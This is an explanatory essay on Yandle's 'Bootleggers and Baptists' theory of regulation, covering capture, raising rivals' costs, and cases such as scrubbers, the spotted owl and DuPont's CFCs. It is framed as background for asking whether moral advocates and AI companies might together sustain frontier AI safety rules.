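# Bootleggers and Baptists: how moral advocates and firms sustain safety rules, and whether they would do so for frontier AI

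## What the theory says and where it came from

"Bootleggers and Baptists" is a theory about why governments adopt restrictive rules and why the rules last. The American economist Bruce Yandle proposed it in 1983. In his account, a restriction is most likely to be adopted and to last when two groups want it: people who think the restricted activity is wrong or dangerous, and people who make money because of the restriction. He called the first group Baptists, after the churchgoers who lobbied against Sunday liquor sales, and the second group bootleggers, after the illegal sellers who gained customers when the legal shops closed. Economists have since broadened both terms, so a Baptist need not be religious and may be right about the danger, and a bootlegger is usually a lawful business. The two form a coalition whenever their efforts support the same rule, even if they never talk to each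 other.

The theory suggests how a safety rule could stay in force after the danger behind it had shrunk. This could happen with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If the people who fear catastrophic harm from AI and the few companies that train these models came to want the same restrictions, those restrictions might remain even if the evidence of danger weakened.

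### A puzzle about costly rules

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the article that launched the theory, describes some of what he had found as an academic studying government regulation of business. Regulators had made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a plant-wide target would have controlled pollution equally well for much less money. New cars had catalytic converters that worked only with unleaded petrol. Leaded was cheaper, so some drivers bought it, ruined the converters and put out more pollution than a slightly modified engine would have. Like others in his field, Yandle decided that regulators knew too little economics and should be taught more.

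In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, where he reviewed rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other agencies. He found that many of the regulators already knew quite a bit of economics. Company representatives puzzled him more. They did not always oppose the costly rules, and occasionally they feared that the Council would succeed in getting rid of one. Firms that pay to comply with a rule should be glad to see it go, and Yandle returned to his university unable to explain why some were not.

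To explain wasteful regulation, Yandle dropped two assumptions. The first was that regulators were trying to minimize costs to society and failing. Perhaps they were instead trying to limit their own trouble from mistakes, enforcement work and legislators whose home industries had suffered. A simple rule that applies to everyone leaves less room for error and is easier to enforce, however much money it wastes. The second assumption was that firms were the victims of regulation. But firms and their workers want protection from competition, new technology and losses, and a carefully drafted rule can provide it while the public sees only a measure for its own good.

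Yandle's 1983 article spends a few sentences on the liquor example. Sunday closing laws shut bars and liquor stores. Baptists lobbied for the laws, bootleggers gained from them, and regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer. Yandle gave no figures, named no state and gave no example of a bootlegger speaking to a legislator. He used the example as an illustration, and the actual history of Sunday bans may or may not fit it.

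In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that a Baptist might gladly support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, but a bootlegger would not, because he would lose his customers. The bootlegger wants a ban on legal *selling*, which removes only his competitors.

### Stigler, Peltzman and what Yandle added

The economist George Stigler of the University of Chicago had already offered an explanation in 1971 of why firms might like regulation. Before that, most economists had long assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. Political scientists and historians such as Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein had described regulated industries manipulating agencies, but this work largely lacked a theory, according to Carrigan and Coglianese's essay *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler supplied one in *The theory of economic regulation*,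 which treated regulation as a product that politicians sell and industries buy. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

Stigler listed four things an industry can want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, measures that hold back substitutes or encourage complementary products, and fixed prices. Cash is usually not the best of these. Stigler's example was the American quota system for oil imports, which raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year. If the refiners had asked the Treasury for money instead, they would have had to share it with every new refiner it attracted. A limit on competition keeps the gain with existing firms. Economists use the term "rent" for income that a firm earns only because a rule limits competition.

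The industry gets its rule in exchange for votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, fund-raising or jobs for party workers. The public seldom fights back because each consumer loses too little to make it worth finding out about the loss and acting against it.

Stigler's evidence only weakly supported his thesis. He found that in the early 1930s American states set looser weight limits for trucks where farms had many trucks and where long railway hauls meant that trucks took less business from the railways. He attributed this to the farm and railway lobbies. Carrigan and Coglianese cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's alternative explanation that states with long hauls may have had fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people there. Later events also fit Stigler's thesis poorly. Within about a decade the United States had deregulated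 airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, and had adopted many environmental and consumer rules that industry fought.

Sam Peltzman, who formalised the theory in 1976, made it less one-sided. In his model, the regulator seeks as much political support as possible from both consumers and producers. The regulator therefore favours the industry only until a further favour would lose as much support among consumers as it would win among producers. As a result, the public gets some of what it wants, and no group gets everything.

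Yandle called his own theory a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman. It adds a role for the public reasons that people give for rules. Stigler had little patience with such reasons, and wrote that saying the oil quotas served national defence would raise "uproarious laughter at the Petroleum Club". In Yandle's account, "it takes both" moral appeals and campaign contributions, because a politician who takes an industry's money still needs a reason to give the voters, and campaigners with a fine cause still need somebody to fund them.

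### Coalition and capture

Regulatory capture means the steering of regulation toward the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. The phrase does not appear in Stigler's 1971 article, and people often apply it to any rule that suits an industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that the steering must be consistent or repeated and that the industry must do it on purpose. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore define the public interest precisely enough that someone could show the definition to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. They must also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Profit alone doesn't prove capture, because a firm can profit by coincidence or from a rule that benefits everyone.

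Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the rule or replaced it entirely. Under weak capture, the industry's influence has made the rule worse, but the rule is still better than none. They suspect that weak capture is common, and they object to demanding deregulation at any sign of influence.

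A coalition is looser than capture, because the Baptists can be right and the rule can be good even if the bootleggers profit. Yandle gave an example in 1999. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulators closed millions of acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres to comply. But its competitors lost access to more than five million federal acres, lumber prices rose sharply, and Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter earnings rose 81 per cent to $86.6 million. Yandle took these figures from a 1992 *Wall Street Journal* report, along with the detail that the company employed biologists to search for owl habitat on land it didn't own.

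The company clearly gained, and its use of biologists at least hints at intent. Yandle did not show that the owls could have survived without the forest, or that the company's searches caused the closures. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, he would have needed to show both before calling it capture.

The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Yandle later wrote that once you know the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere". If every rule has bootleggers, someone judging a particular rule learns very little from finding them.

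### Three claims in one theory

Yandle's theory bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that a coalition can get rules adopted that neither campaigners nor firms could get adopted alone. Yandle wrote in 1983 that favour-seeking succeeds best where an overarching public concern has a "solution" that can move money to particular groups. Examples of successful coalitions cannot establish the claim without a comparison to proposals that only campaigners or only firms backed, including those that failed.

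Another claim is that Baptists may care mostly about the principle and leave the drafting to whoever stands to gain from it. Yandle argued in 1999 that in environmental law, a firm that already uses a technology or holds its patent will prefer a rule that prescribes the technology over one that sets a result and lets each firm find the cheapest way to achieve it. Owners of existing plants benefit from limits that are stricter for new plants. Yandle treated such provisions as clues to a coalition. The evidence for the claim about drafting is in the text of the rule and in who asked for which clause.

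The theory's most ambitious claim is about durability. In the 1999 essay, Yandle said that "durable social regulation" comes about when both groups demand it. The Cato Institute's summary of Smith and Yandle's 2014 book *Bootleggers and Baptists* makes the stronger claim that both groups must support a regulation if it is to "emerge and endure". Taken literally, that claim is false if even one long-lived rule had only one group behind it. A milder version, that a coalition makes a rule last longer, is easier to believe but hard to prove, because rules last for many other reasons.

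Carpenter and Moss give the example of federal standards on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms that had already paid to meet the standards no longer pressed for changes to them. He wrote in 1992 that the cost of compliance was presumably now keeping newcomers out. He may be right, but the standards could equally have lasted because of inertia or public support, or because the filibuster, the two chambers of Congress and the presidential veto make almost any American policy hard to change.

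### Who does what

The Baptists supply the public justification for a rule, which helps politicians let voters feel that they are endorsing something decent. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, because people who believe in a rule will complain when others break it. Bootleggers need this monitoring, since a restriction on competitors is worth little if nobody enforces it, and they benefit from it without funding it. The bootleggers, who are much less visible, supply money and lobbying, funded by the profits they expect the rule to bring.

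Bootleggers and Baptists don't need to strike a bargain. The summary of *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle*, an essay collection edited by Boudreaux and Meiners, describes the combination of reformers and special interests as often "odd and unintentional". Money can still pass between them, and J. F. Shogren published a paper in 1990 on how far bootleggers should subsidise Baptists.

### What can break the arrangement

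Yandle thought of a rule as the settled outcome of a hard-fought fight. The winners will defend it, so it stays in place until something from outside disturbs it. He asked readers to imagine being a regulatory czar, free to reform the process but still subject to all the usual political forces. He thought the czar would succeed most easily by cutting paperwork, because that saves firms and regulators trouble and lets the winners keep what they gained. The interests that had produced the rules would oppose other reforms.

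He then listed the shocks that might weaken the demand for a rule. New technology can make a rule that once protected a company hold it back. AT&T had a monopoly built on telephone wires, but regulation barred it from the new fields that microwave links, satellites and computers opened up, which promised more growth and profit. Population change can make the patterns of production and distribution that a rule supports too expensive to maintain. A change in input prices can do the same, since firms seek rules that suit the prices they expect. When energy prices jumped in the 1970s, the rules became much more costly for regulated truckers, who had to take roundabout routes and drive back empty. Finally, new information from scholars and journalists may lead voters, taxpayers or consumers to discover that a rule costs them more than it gives them.

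Other shocks affect the institutions that supply regulation, by which Yandle meant the career incentives of an agency's staff, how the agency is organised, and the congressional committees that oversee it. He cited a finding by Barry Weingast and Mark Moran that the FTC's conduct varied with how conservative or liberal its congressional committees were. Another study, by Roger Faith, Donald Leavens and Robert Tollison, found that the FTC was less likely to act against firms headquartered in the districts of those committees' members. Yandle concluded that reformers have their best chance when such institutions are already changing for other reasons. He also gave some credit to individuals, including Alfred Kahn, who had run the agency that regulated the airlines.

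Most of this list concerns the bootleggers, since technology, population and input costs change what a rule is worth to the firms it protects. New information comes closest to the reason for the rule, but Yandle had in mind consumers who notice what the rule costs them. He did not discuss Baptists who learn that the danger was smaller than they had feared. He also did not ask what happens when the moral argument fails and the profits remain, which is the most important case for a safety rule.

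Susan Dudley, a regulatory economist who served under several administrations, reviewed the theory in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018). She observed that companies generally favour less regulation, yet coalitions often form to resist the removal of individual rules. She also found that regulatory institutions can either counteract or reinforce these pressures.

Yandle ended the 1983 article cheerfully, writing that bootleggers and Baptists may have been agitating for a century or more, but the saloon is still with us, and usually on Sundays too. Their coalition is an odd namesake for a theory of lasting rules, since it mostly failed to keep bars closed.

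Anyone judging a particular rule should first ask who gains from it and by how much. If no firm profits from the restriction, there are no bootleggers and the theory doesn't apply. If a firm does profit, the next question is whether it also works for the rule, as the campaigners do, or merely benefits from what others won. Both questions should be answered before asking what would happen to the rule if the evidence and argument that the activity is dangerous enough to restrict became weaker while the profits stayed the same.

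## Working out which firms gain from a rule

A safety rule usually costs a firm money, but the firm can still come out ahead if the rule pushes up the price of what it sells. If the firm goes on selling the same quantity, the effect on its profit is

change in profit = q × Δp − F

where q is the number of units the firm sells in a year, Δp is the rise in price that the rule causes, and F is what the firm spends each year on complying. Dividing by q gives the same test in another form: the firm gains if the price rises by more than compliance costs it per unit.

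### A worked example

Suppose two large firms sell 40 units a year each and ten small firms sell 2 units a year each, all at $10 a unit. The government makes every firm install safety equipment that costs $40 a year, whatever the firm's size. A small firm takes in $20 a year, so it couldn't pay for the equipment even if its goods cost nothing to make. All ten small firms close, and 20 of the 100 units disappear from the market.

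Suppose also that the price rises by $1 for every 10 units withdrawn. The price reaches $12, still far too low to bring a small firm back. Each large firm now earns an extra $2 on each of its 40 units, or $80, and spends $40 on the equipment, so it is $40 a year better off.

Customers pay for this, spending $160 more than before on the 80 units still sold. Half of that covers the equipment, and half is extra profit for the two large firms. The people who used to buy the other 20 units go without. The formula leaves out the accidents that the equipment prevents, so it doesn't show whether the rule is a good one.

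If the rule instead charges firms $1 for every unit sold, a large firm still pays $40 a year, but a small firm pays only $2. If the small firms were just breaking even at $10, some will close until the price rises enough to cover the charge. Once five have closed, the market has lost 10 units, the price is $11, and the other five break even again. Each large firm collects an extra $40 from its customers and pays $40 to the government, so it gains nothing.

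The large firms can't do better than that under the charge, because at $11 every small firm is at least as well off as before and has no new reason to leave. They could easily do worse. If the small firms had been earning a comfortable margin, none would close, the price would stay at $10, and each large firm would lose $40.

The equipment rule and the charge each cost a large firm $1 per unit, but a small firm pays $20 per unit for the equipment and $1 for the charge. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a firm gains from a rule or practice that costs its competitors more than it costs the firm itself.

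### The general condition

The phrase comes from Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a short paper on competition law. They modelled a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm is sure to profit if, at its original output, the price it can charge goes up by more than its own average cost. How far the price goes up depends on the small firms' costs and on how easily customers can do without the product. If the dominant firm keeps its output steady, their model implies that

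Δp = ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / (ε_s × (1 − s))]

Here ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit, and s is the dominant firm's share of the market. The elasticities ε and ε_s are the percentages by which customers cut their purchases and small firms expand their output when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 0.5 and ε_s is 1, the denominator is 2 and the price rises by half of the small firms' extra cost. A rule that cost the small firms $2 a unit would therefore raise the price by $1, and the dominant firm would gain as long as the rule cost it less than $1 a unit.

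Salop and Scheffman thought that raising competitors' costs was a better way to hurt them than a price war. A firm that cuts its prices to ruin a competitor loses money straight away, and loses it faster than the competitor does because it sells more. A firm that raises its competitors' costs can profit at once, even if none of them closes. A compulsory product standard, for example, can shut out competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

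Firms can also raise their rivals' costs without a government rule. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement, which raised costs more for small firms that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machines. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the early theory dealt with costs like these, which grow with output. Their paper deals with fixed costs, like the $40 in the example above.

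### What the example assumes

The large firms' gain of $40 depends on several conditions, and a real market may fail any of them.

The large firms' gain depends on no one filling the gap, including the large firms themselves. If each made 5 more units, the price would settle at $11, and the gain on its original 40 units would only just pay for the equipment. Its only net gain would be whatever it earned on the extra five. A new firm big enough to afford the equipment, or a foreign supplier whom the rule doesn't reach, could bring in 20 units and return the price to $10, leaving each large firm $40 a year worse off.

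The small firms must also be unable to share the cost. If all ten merged, the combined firm would pay $40 on 20 units, or $2 a unit, and might well survive. Customers must have no close substitute, or they will leave when the price rises. The example also assumes that the rule does not affect demand, but a safety rule may reassure customers. The price could then rise without any firm closing, and customers might be better off even at the higher price.

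An estimate of which firms gain from a rule has to include a guess about entry and expansion over several years, and that guess is usually the weakest part. Counting the firms that can afford to comply gives information only about F.

### Signs in the text of a rule

The formula helps explain Yandle's clues to a coalition, such as compulsory technology and stricter treatment of new plants. Each is a way for a rule to raise the price by more than it costs some of the firms it covers.

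A cost that doesn't depend on a firm's size, such as that of a permit application, a laboratory or a safety test of an AI model, is small per unit for a firm with large sales. Pashigian's *How Large and Small Plants Fare Under Environmental Regulation* found that American environmental rules had reduced the number of plants and raised their average size in industries with major clean-up problems, as the worked example would suggest. This finding doesn't prove that the surviving plants made more money, because they had to pay for the clean-up too.

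Stricter limits for new plants protect existing ones even if all firms are the same size. Suppose a newcomer could build a plant and sell profitably at $10.50. Existing firms can't hold the price above $10.50 for long, because a newcomer would build. If a rule adds $2 a unit to costs at new plants only, the price can climb to $12.50 before a newcomer builds, and F for the existing firms is zero. Yandle saw the same pattern in products. Companies with an approved drug or insecticide benefit when campaigners ask regulators to be cautious about new ones, some of which may be less dangerous than what is already on sale.

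Pollution controls cost less to design into a plant than to add later, which is a reasonable argument for treating new plants more strictly. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, accept this argument but add that American limits on new plants have typically been much stricter than the difference in cost justifies. They also cite evidence that stricter limits on new plants lead owners to keep old ones running longer, which may increase pollution.

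If a rule prescribes a technology, F is zero for a firm that already uses it, and a firm that owns the patent earns royalties. Similarly, a requirement to blend ethanol into petrol gives ethanol makers customers they might not otherwise have had.

A limit on output can enrich a whole industry. Go back to the original twelve firms and suppose that each unit costs $8 to make. The government orders every firm to cut production by a tenth, so total output falls from 100 to 90 and the price rises to $11. A large firm used to make $2 on each of 40 units, or $80. It now makes $3 on each of 36 units, or $108. The small firms gain in the same proportion. The firms have restricted supply as a cartel would, and the government catches anyone who cheats. If a $1 tax had brought about the same cut in output, each large firm would have been left with $2 on 36 units, or $72, and would have been worse off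 than at the start. (The formula at the top of this section needs an adjustment here, because the firm sells less. From the gain of 36 × $1, subtract the $2 profit on each of the 4 units it gave up, which leaves $28.)

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1975 that this difference explains why governments so often limit pollution directly when most economists would tax it. Yohe, in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, summarizes their reasoning as being that the regulated firms prefer limits and have the means to get them. He replies that economists aren't always right to prefer taxes, since a direct limit can work better under uncertainty. If so, a government might choose limits without pressure from industry. Keohane and colleagues note that Buchanan and Tullock simply assumed industry would prevail. They also say that the theories of this kind they reviewed, however persuasive,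 still lacked empirical confirmation.

Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, tried to test whether firms gain from a rule by looking at share prices. They reasoned that if investors expect a rule to raise an industry's profits, its share prices should jump when the rule becomes more likely. They reported such jumps for cotton-textile companies around the federal cotton dust standard, and for copper, lead and zinc smelters after 1973. That year the Supreme Court let stand a ruling against new pollution in areas whose air was cleaner than national standards required, which made it harder to build new smelters there. Share prices react to many things at once, though, and John Hughes, Wesley Magat and William Ricks disputed the cotton dust finding when they re-examined the standard in 1986.

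### Scrubbers and high-sulphur coal

Yandle gave the American scrubber rule his "bootlegger-Baptist award for the 1970s". The companies that gained from the rule didn't have to comply with it.

Coal contains sulphur, which turns into sulphur dioxide when a power plant burns it. A plant can emit less by burning low-sulphur coal or by installing a scrubber, which removes the gas from the smoke by a chemical reaction. In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide for every million British thermal units of heat in the fuel, and let them choose how to meet the limit. About half of the country's coal lay west of the Mississippi, and most of that was low in sulphur. Eastern coal generally contained much more sulphur, so eastern mines could expect to lose customers.

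The standard account of what happened next is Ackerman and Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air/Trading Filth (A)* (2011), a teaching case, follows the article from which the book grew. Environmental groups had spent years in court with electricity companies that wanted to build smokestacks up to 1,000 feet high, which would spread the pollution instead of reducing it. The groups came to believe that compulsory scrubbers would prevent this sort of evasion. Congressional staff who wanted to protect regions with clean air took up the idea in 1976. Eastern coal producers, who had until then sided with the electricity companies against strict standards, now backed the most expensive option.

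Low-sulphur coal typically cost about 20 per cent more than high-sulphur coal, according to Smith and Randle in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*. A plant would pay the extra if that saved it from buying a scrubber. Once the law required a scrubber, the plant could burn the cheaper local high-sulphur coal and still meet the limit. In the terms of the formula, the eastern producers kept sales they would otherwise have lost, and their F was zero because the electricity companies paid for the scrubbers.

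The Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 required new plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur that untreated fuel would have given off, so plants could no longer comply just by burning low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups backed the requirement, and at least one of their lawyers used the eastern coal producers' argument. Joseph Brecher, speaking for the Sierra Club, complained that cheap western coal was making it hard to sell high-sulphur eastern coal.

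The electricity companies were much less happy. American Electric Power, the largest privately owned one, had spent $3.5 million in the mid-1970s on advertisements attacking scrubbers, according to *Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers* in Environmental Law Reporter. But during the 1976 legislative fight, the industry focused on the provisions protecting clean-air regions, and no well-funded group put much effort into questioning the scrubber clause.

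The coalition broke up as soon as the details changed. To turn the new law into a numerical standard, the EPA proposed in 1978 that all new plants remove 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. By early 1979 its planning staff preferred to cut the limit from 1.2 pounds to 0.55 and let each plant choose its own mix of scrubbing and cleaner coal. The environmental groups wanted full scrubbing in the West as well, but they regarded the lower limit as a victory. The eastern producers opposed it because even a scrubbed plant couldn't burn the dirtiest coal and stay under 0.55. The electricity companies, which wanted no further costs, joined them. The EPA settled on a compromise in which a plant could remove as little as 70 per cent if it stayed under 0.6 pounds, but otherwise had to remove 90 per cent and stay under 1.2.

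The cost of this is disputed. According to Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*, Ackerman and Hassler put the waste at tens of billions of dollars and predicted dirtier air in some of the most populous areas. Smith and Randle, who had both worked on the subject at the EPA, replied that this criticism applied to the 1978 proposal and that the agency had adopted something cheaper. By their estimate, new plants would spend $48 billion on equipment between 1983 and 2000 under the final standard, compared with $40 billion under the 1971 standard and $82 billion under the 1978 proposal. They also expected the final standard to reduce emissions in every region, and by 14 per cent nationally in 1995. That forecast relied on a cheaper type of scrubber that no American power plant was yet operating.

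One detail in Smith and Randle's defence supports the other side. They say the EPA's own study found the lower uniform limit about as cost-effective as the final standard, with differences in cost and emissions too small for the model to measure reliably. If the two options cost the same and reduced pollution equally, the choice between them mattered mostly to coal sellers.

In 1990, Congress capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants, including old ones, and issued permits that plants could trade, aiming to halve emissions. It also removed the percentage requirement for new coal plants from the Clean Air Act. A plant could once again buy cleaner coal if that was the cheapest way to comply, and many did. But some of the old arrangement survived. The EPA kept its percentage requirements for new plants in its regulations for another decade and a half, and Congress set aside extra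 permits for old plants that installed scrubbers. Congress also gave nearly all the permits to existing plants for free. According to Keohane and colleagues, less than 3 per cent were sold at auction. The free permits were worth money to the firms that already had plants, and newcomers had to buy theirs.

### Weyerhaeuser and the spotted owl

The logging restrictions that protected the northern spotted owl limited timber output, mostly on federal land. For each acre where Weyerhaeuser restricted logging, at least fifteen acres of competing timber left the market.

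In the first quarter of 1992, the company's profit rose 81 per cent, or about $39 million. This increase is net of whatever the company lost on its restricted land, so it corresponds to the whole of q × Δp − F.

The logging restrictions to protect the owl don't account for all $39 million. The first quarter of 1991 fell in a recession, when builders were buying little lumber, so some of the recovery would have come anyway. The *Wall Street Journal* report of June 1992 on which Yandle relied called the profits "owl-driven", but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the restrictions from that of the upturn in building. That would require an estimate of what lumber would have cost in 1992 had the federal forests stayed open.

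Only part of the timber industry gained. A company with its own forests could sell its logs for more, but a sawmill that bought logs from the federal forests had to pay more for them, if it could get them at all. When a rule limits the supply of something, the firms that own it gain at the expense of the firms that need to buy it, so an industry is often too large a unit for working out who gains.

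### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in a paper that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed this, but promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making the gases if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. It began to look for substitutes, but cut the search back in the early 1980s when further regulation seemed unlikely.

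In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep and unexpected loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFC production. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve production and consumption by the end of the 1990s.

On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three American senators that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic reductions in CFCs. On 15 March a panel of scientists convened by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere too, and that CFCs were probably the main cause of the Antarctic losses. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

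It could expect to profit from the limits in two ways. While production was falling, the remaining CFCs would sell for more, and the American government gave producers their quotas for free, based on what they had made in 1986. Congress recognized this and taxed CFCs from 1990, starting at $1.37 a pound for the most common types, which took back much of the gain. The twelve-firm example showed the same difference between a limit and a tax.

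The other source of profit was the substitutes. The most promising one for refrigerators and car air conditioners was HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine and so does not destroy ozone. In 1986 nobody was making it in commercial quantities, and DuPont said it would need about five years to bring substitutes to market. HFC-134a would also cost several times as much as the gas it replaced, so hardly anyone would buy it while CFCs remained legal and cheap. A worldwide limit on CFCs would create the market, and few companies were as well placed as DuPont to supply it. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont's regulatory strategy followed from this commercial interest.

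Maxwell and Briscoe may be right, but the timing of DuPont's shift fits a response to the science at least as well. DuPont was already a leader in research on substitutes in the 1970s, yet it spent that decade resisting restrictions. Its position shifted after scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and it gave up CFCs nine days after the NASA panel's report. American producers also feared another rule that would bind only them, because the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 while much of Europe kept using them. An international limit would at least bind their European competitors too.

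The rule was justified whatever DuPont's reasons were, because CFCs destroy ozone. In their 2022 scientific assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. DuPont made money from its replacement products, and someone who noticed only the profits in 1987 might have wrongly concluded that the danger was invented.

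### Gains, motives and opposition

The economist Robert McCormick, quoted in a Cato Institute (1996) discussion of environmental rules, claimed that behind every public-interest argument for regulation "there is always a private interest lurking in the background". Even if he is right, the private interest doesn't necessarily explain the firm's conduct, let alone the rule. The formula identifies what a firm stood to gain, and inferring its motive from the result is a common mistake.

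Yandle's account of Shell shows how hard it is to establish a firm's motives. Shell left an industry group opposed to the Kyoto climate agreement in 1998, and Friends of the Earth, which had campaigned against the company, took the credit. But Shell also sold natural gas, which was likely to take business from coal under the agreement, and its chairman was talking of promoting gas in countries with large coal reserves. Public pressure and commercial interest would each have led Shell to leave. The scrubber case is more revealing because the EPA once considered a rule that would have suited the environmental groups but hurt the eastern coal producers, and the producers opposed it. A firm's reaction to an equally protective but less profitable version of a rule is much better evidence of its motives than the size of its gain.

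People also tend to overlook firms that gain from a rule but fight it anyway. If Maloney and McCormick read the share prices correctly, investors expected the cotton dust standard to make textile companies more profitable. Yet their trade association fought the standard up to the Supreme Court, where it lost in 1981. DuPont opposed limits on CFCs for more than a decade, although it was better placed than most competitors to sell the alternatives.

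Such opposition may mean that the estimate of the gain is wrong. Managers know their own costs, and they may expect new competitors or substitute products that an outsider's estimate left out. A firm may also rationally turn down a likely gain, because the costs of complying are certain and come first, while the price rise is only a forecast. It may fear that one rule will lead to others, or that accepting the rule will look in court like an admission that its product was dangerous. A trade association also has to represent the members who would lose from the rule.

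A fair test of Yandle's theory would also count the firms that stood to gain from a rule but stayed silent or paid lawyers to stop it.

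## Finding out whether advocates and firms act together

A firm and a campaign group can support the same rule for years without speaking to each other. Yandle still counts them as a coalition, so finding a coalition doesn't show that anyone arranged it. Showing that campaigners and firms work together requires evidence of contact, and the right evidence depends on the kind of contact.

### Four kinds of contact

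In their 2014 book, Yandle and his grandson, the economist Adam Smith, distinguish four ways in which bootleggers and Baptists can operate.

In the "covert" form, a firm makes the moral argument itself. Brian Sloboda, in his review of Smith and Yandle's book, gives the example of an industry that asks for import restrictions on the grounds that they protect consumers from shoddy foreign goods. This doesn't require any campaigners, but some firms invent them. Art Carden, in his review for the Independent Institute, mentions "Astroturf" groups, which special interests create to look like popular movements. Records of who founded and funds such a group would expose it. It is harder to show that a firm doesn't mean what it says about safety, though internal documents might show it.

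Reviewers disagree about what the "non-cooperative" form is. According to the John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the growth of social regulation* (2015), advocates and firms pursue the same goal separately. Sloboda describes a split within one group, with one faction then allying with the other group. For example, firms with a new technology might join campaigners against the harm that older firms still cause. Because this second meaning involves an alliance, anyone who uses the label should say which meaning they intend.

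It is hard to prove that advocates and firms acted separately, because most of the evidence is a lack of known payments or meetings between them. That lack is informative only where the law would have required people to disclose them. Separate lawyers, different arguments and quarrels over details are better evidence. Carden retells a case from the book in which the two groups seem to have worked separately. In late nineteenth-century London, the Salvation Army was drawing drinkers away from pubs and worshippers away from Methodist chapels. Brewers and bar owners worked against it through local government, while Methodists pressed the authorities to enforce permit rules for religious parades.

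In the "cooperative" form, firms support the campaigners directly or join them in a common cause. During the debate over the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, Walmart gave a large donation to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and signed a letter with it and a trade union. Carden notes that the law might have raised the costs of Walmart's rivals. Grant records and joint letters are good evidence of cooperation, and researchers could look for them between AI companies and AI-risk advocates. But a donation doesn't show that the money changed anyone's opinion. Testing that would require comparing the group's position before and after the gift, or comparing the group with similar ones that received nothing.

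The "coordinated" form needs a third party, usually a political leader, to bring the groups together. Sloboda's example is President Clinton, who assembled the housing industry and home-ownership activists to press for changes in lending standards. Invitations, diaries and minutes showing who called the meetings would be useful evidence of this form.

### Why a firm might pay for someone else's campaign

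In *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, Shogren (1990) asked how much a profit-seeking group should subsidize a moral group's lobbying. He concluded that it should contribute something unless certain conditions hold. He also argued that the subsidy hides rent-seeking.

A small example with invented numbers shows why a firm might pay. Economists often model lobbying as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose a firm will gain $225,000 if a rule passes. Opponents spend $100,000 against it, and campaigners have $10,000 of their own to spend for it. Legislators trust the campaigners more than they trust the firm, so a dollar of campaigning counts for as much as $4 of the firm's own lobbying. If the firm gives the campaigners a subsidy of s dollars, the chance that the rule passes is

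p = 4 × (10,000 + s) ÷ [4 × (10,000 + s) + 100,000]

The firm wants to make 225,000 × p − s as large as possible.

With no help from the firm, the chance is 40,000 ÷ 140,000, or about 29 per cent. The first dollar of subsidy raises the firm's expected gain by about $4.59. Each further dollar adds less, and the firm should stop at $40,000, where one more dollar would add only about a dollar. At that point the chance is two in three, and the subsidy has raised the firm's expected gain by about $86,000.

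If the firm lobbied in its own name, its best choice would be to spend $10,000, which would raise the chance from 29 to 33 per cent and its expected gain by only about $10,700. Most of the subsidy's value therefore comes from the campaigners' credibility.

In this example, the best subsidy falls to zero under several conditions:

- The campaigners already have $50,000 or more, so an extra dollar from the firm would bring back a dollar at most.
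- Five firms share the gain equally. The first dollar would return only 92 cents to the firm that gave it, so each firm leaves the giving to the others.
- The campaigners' usual supporters give a dollar less for every dollar that the firm gives.
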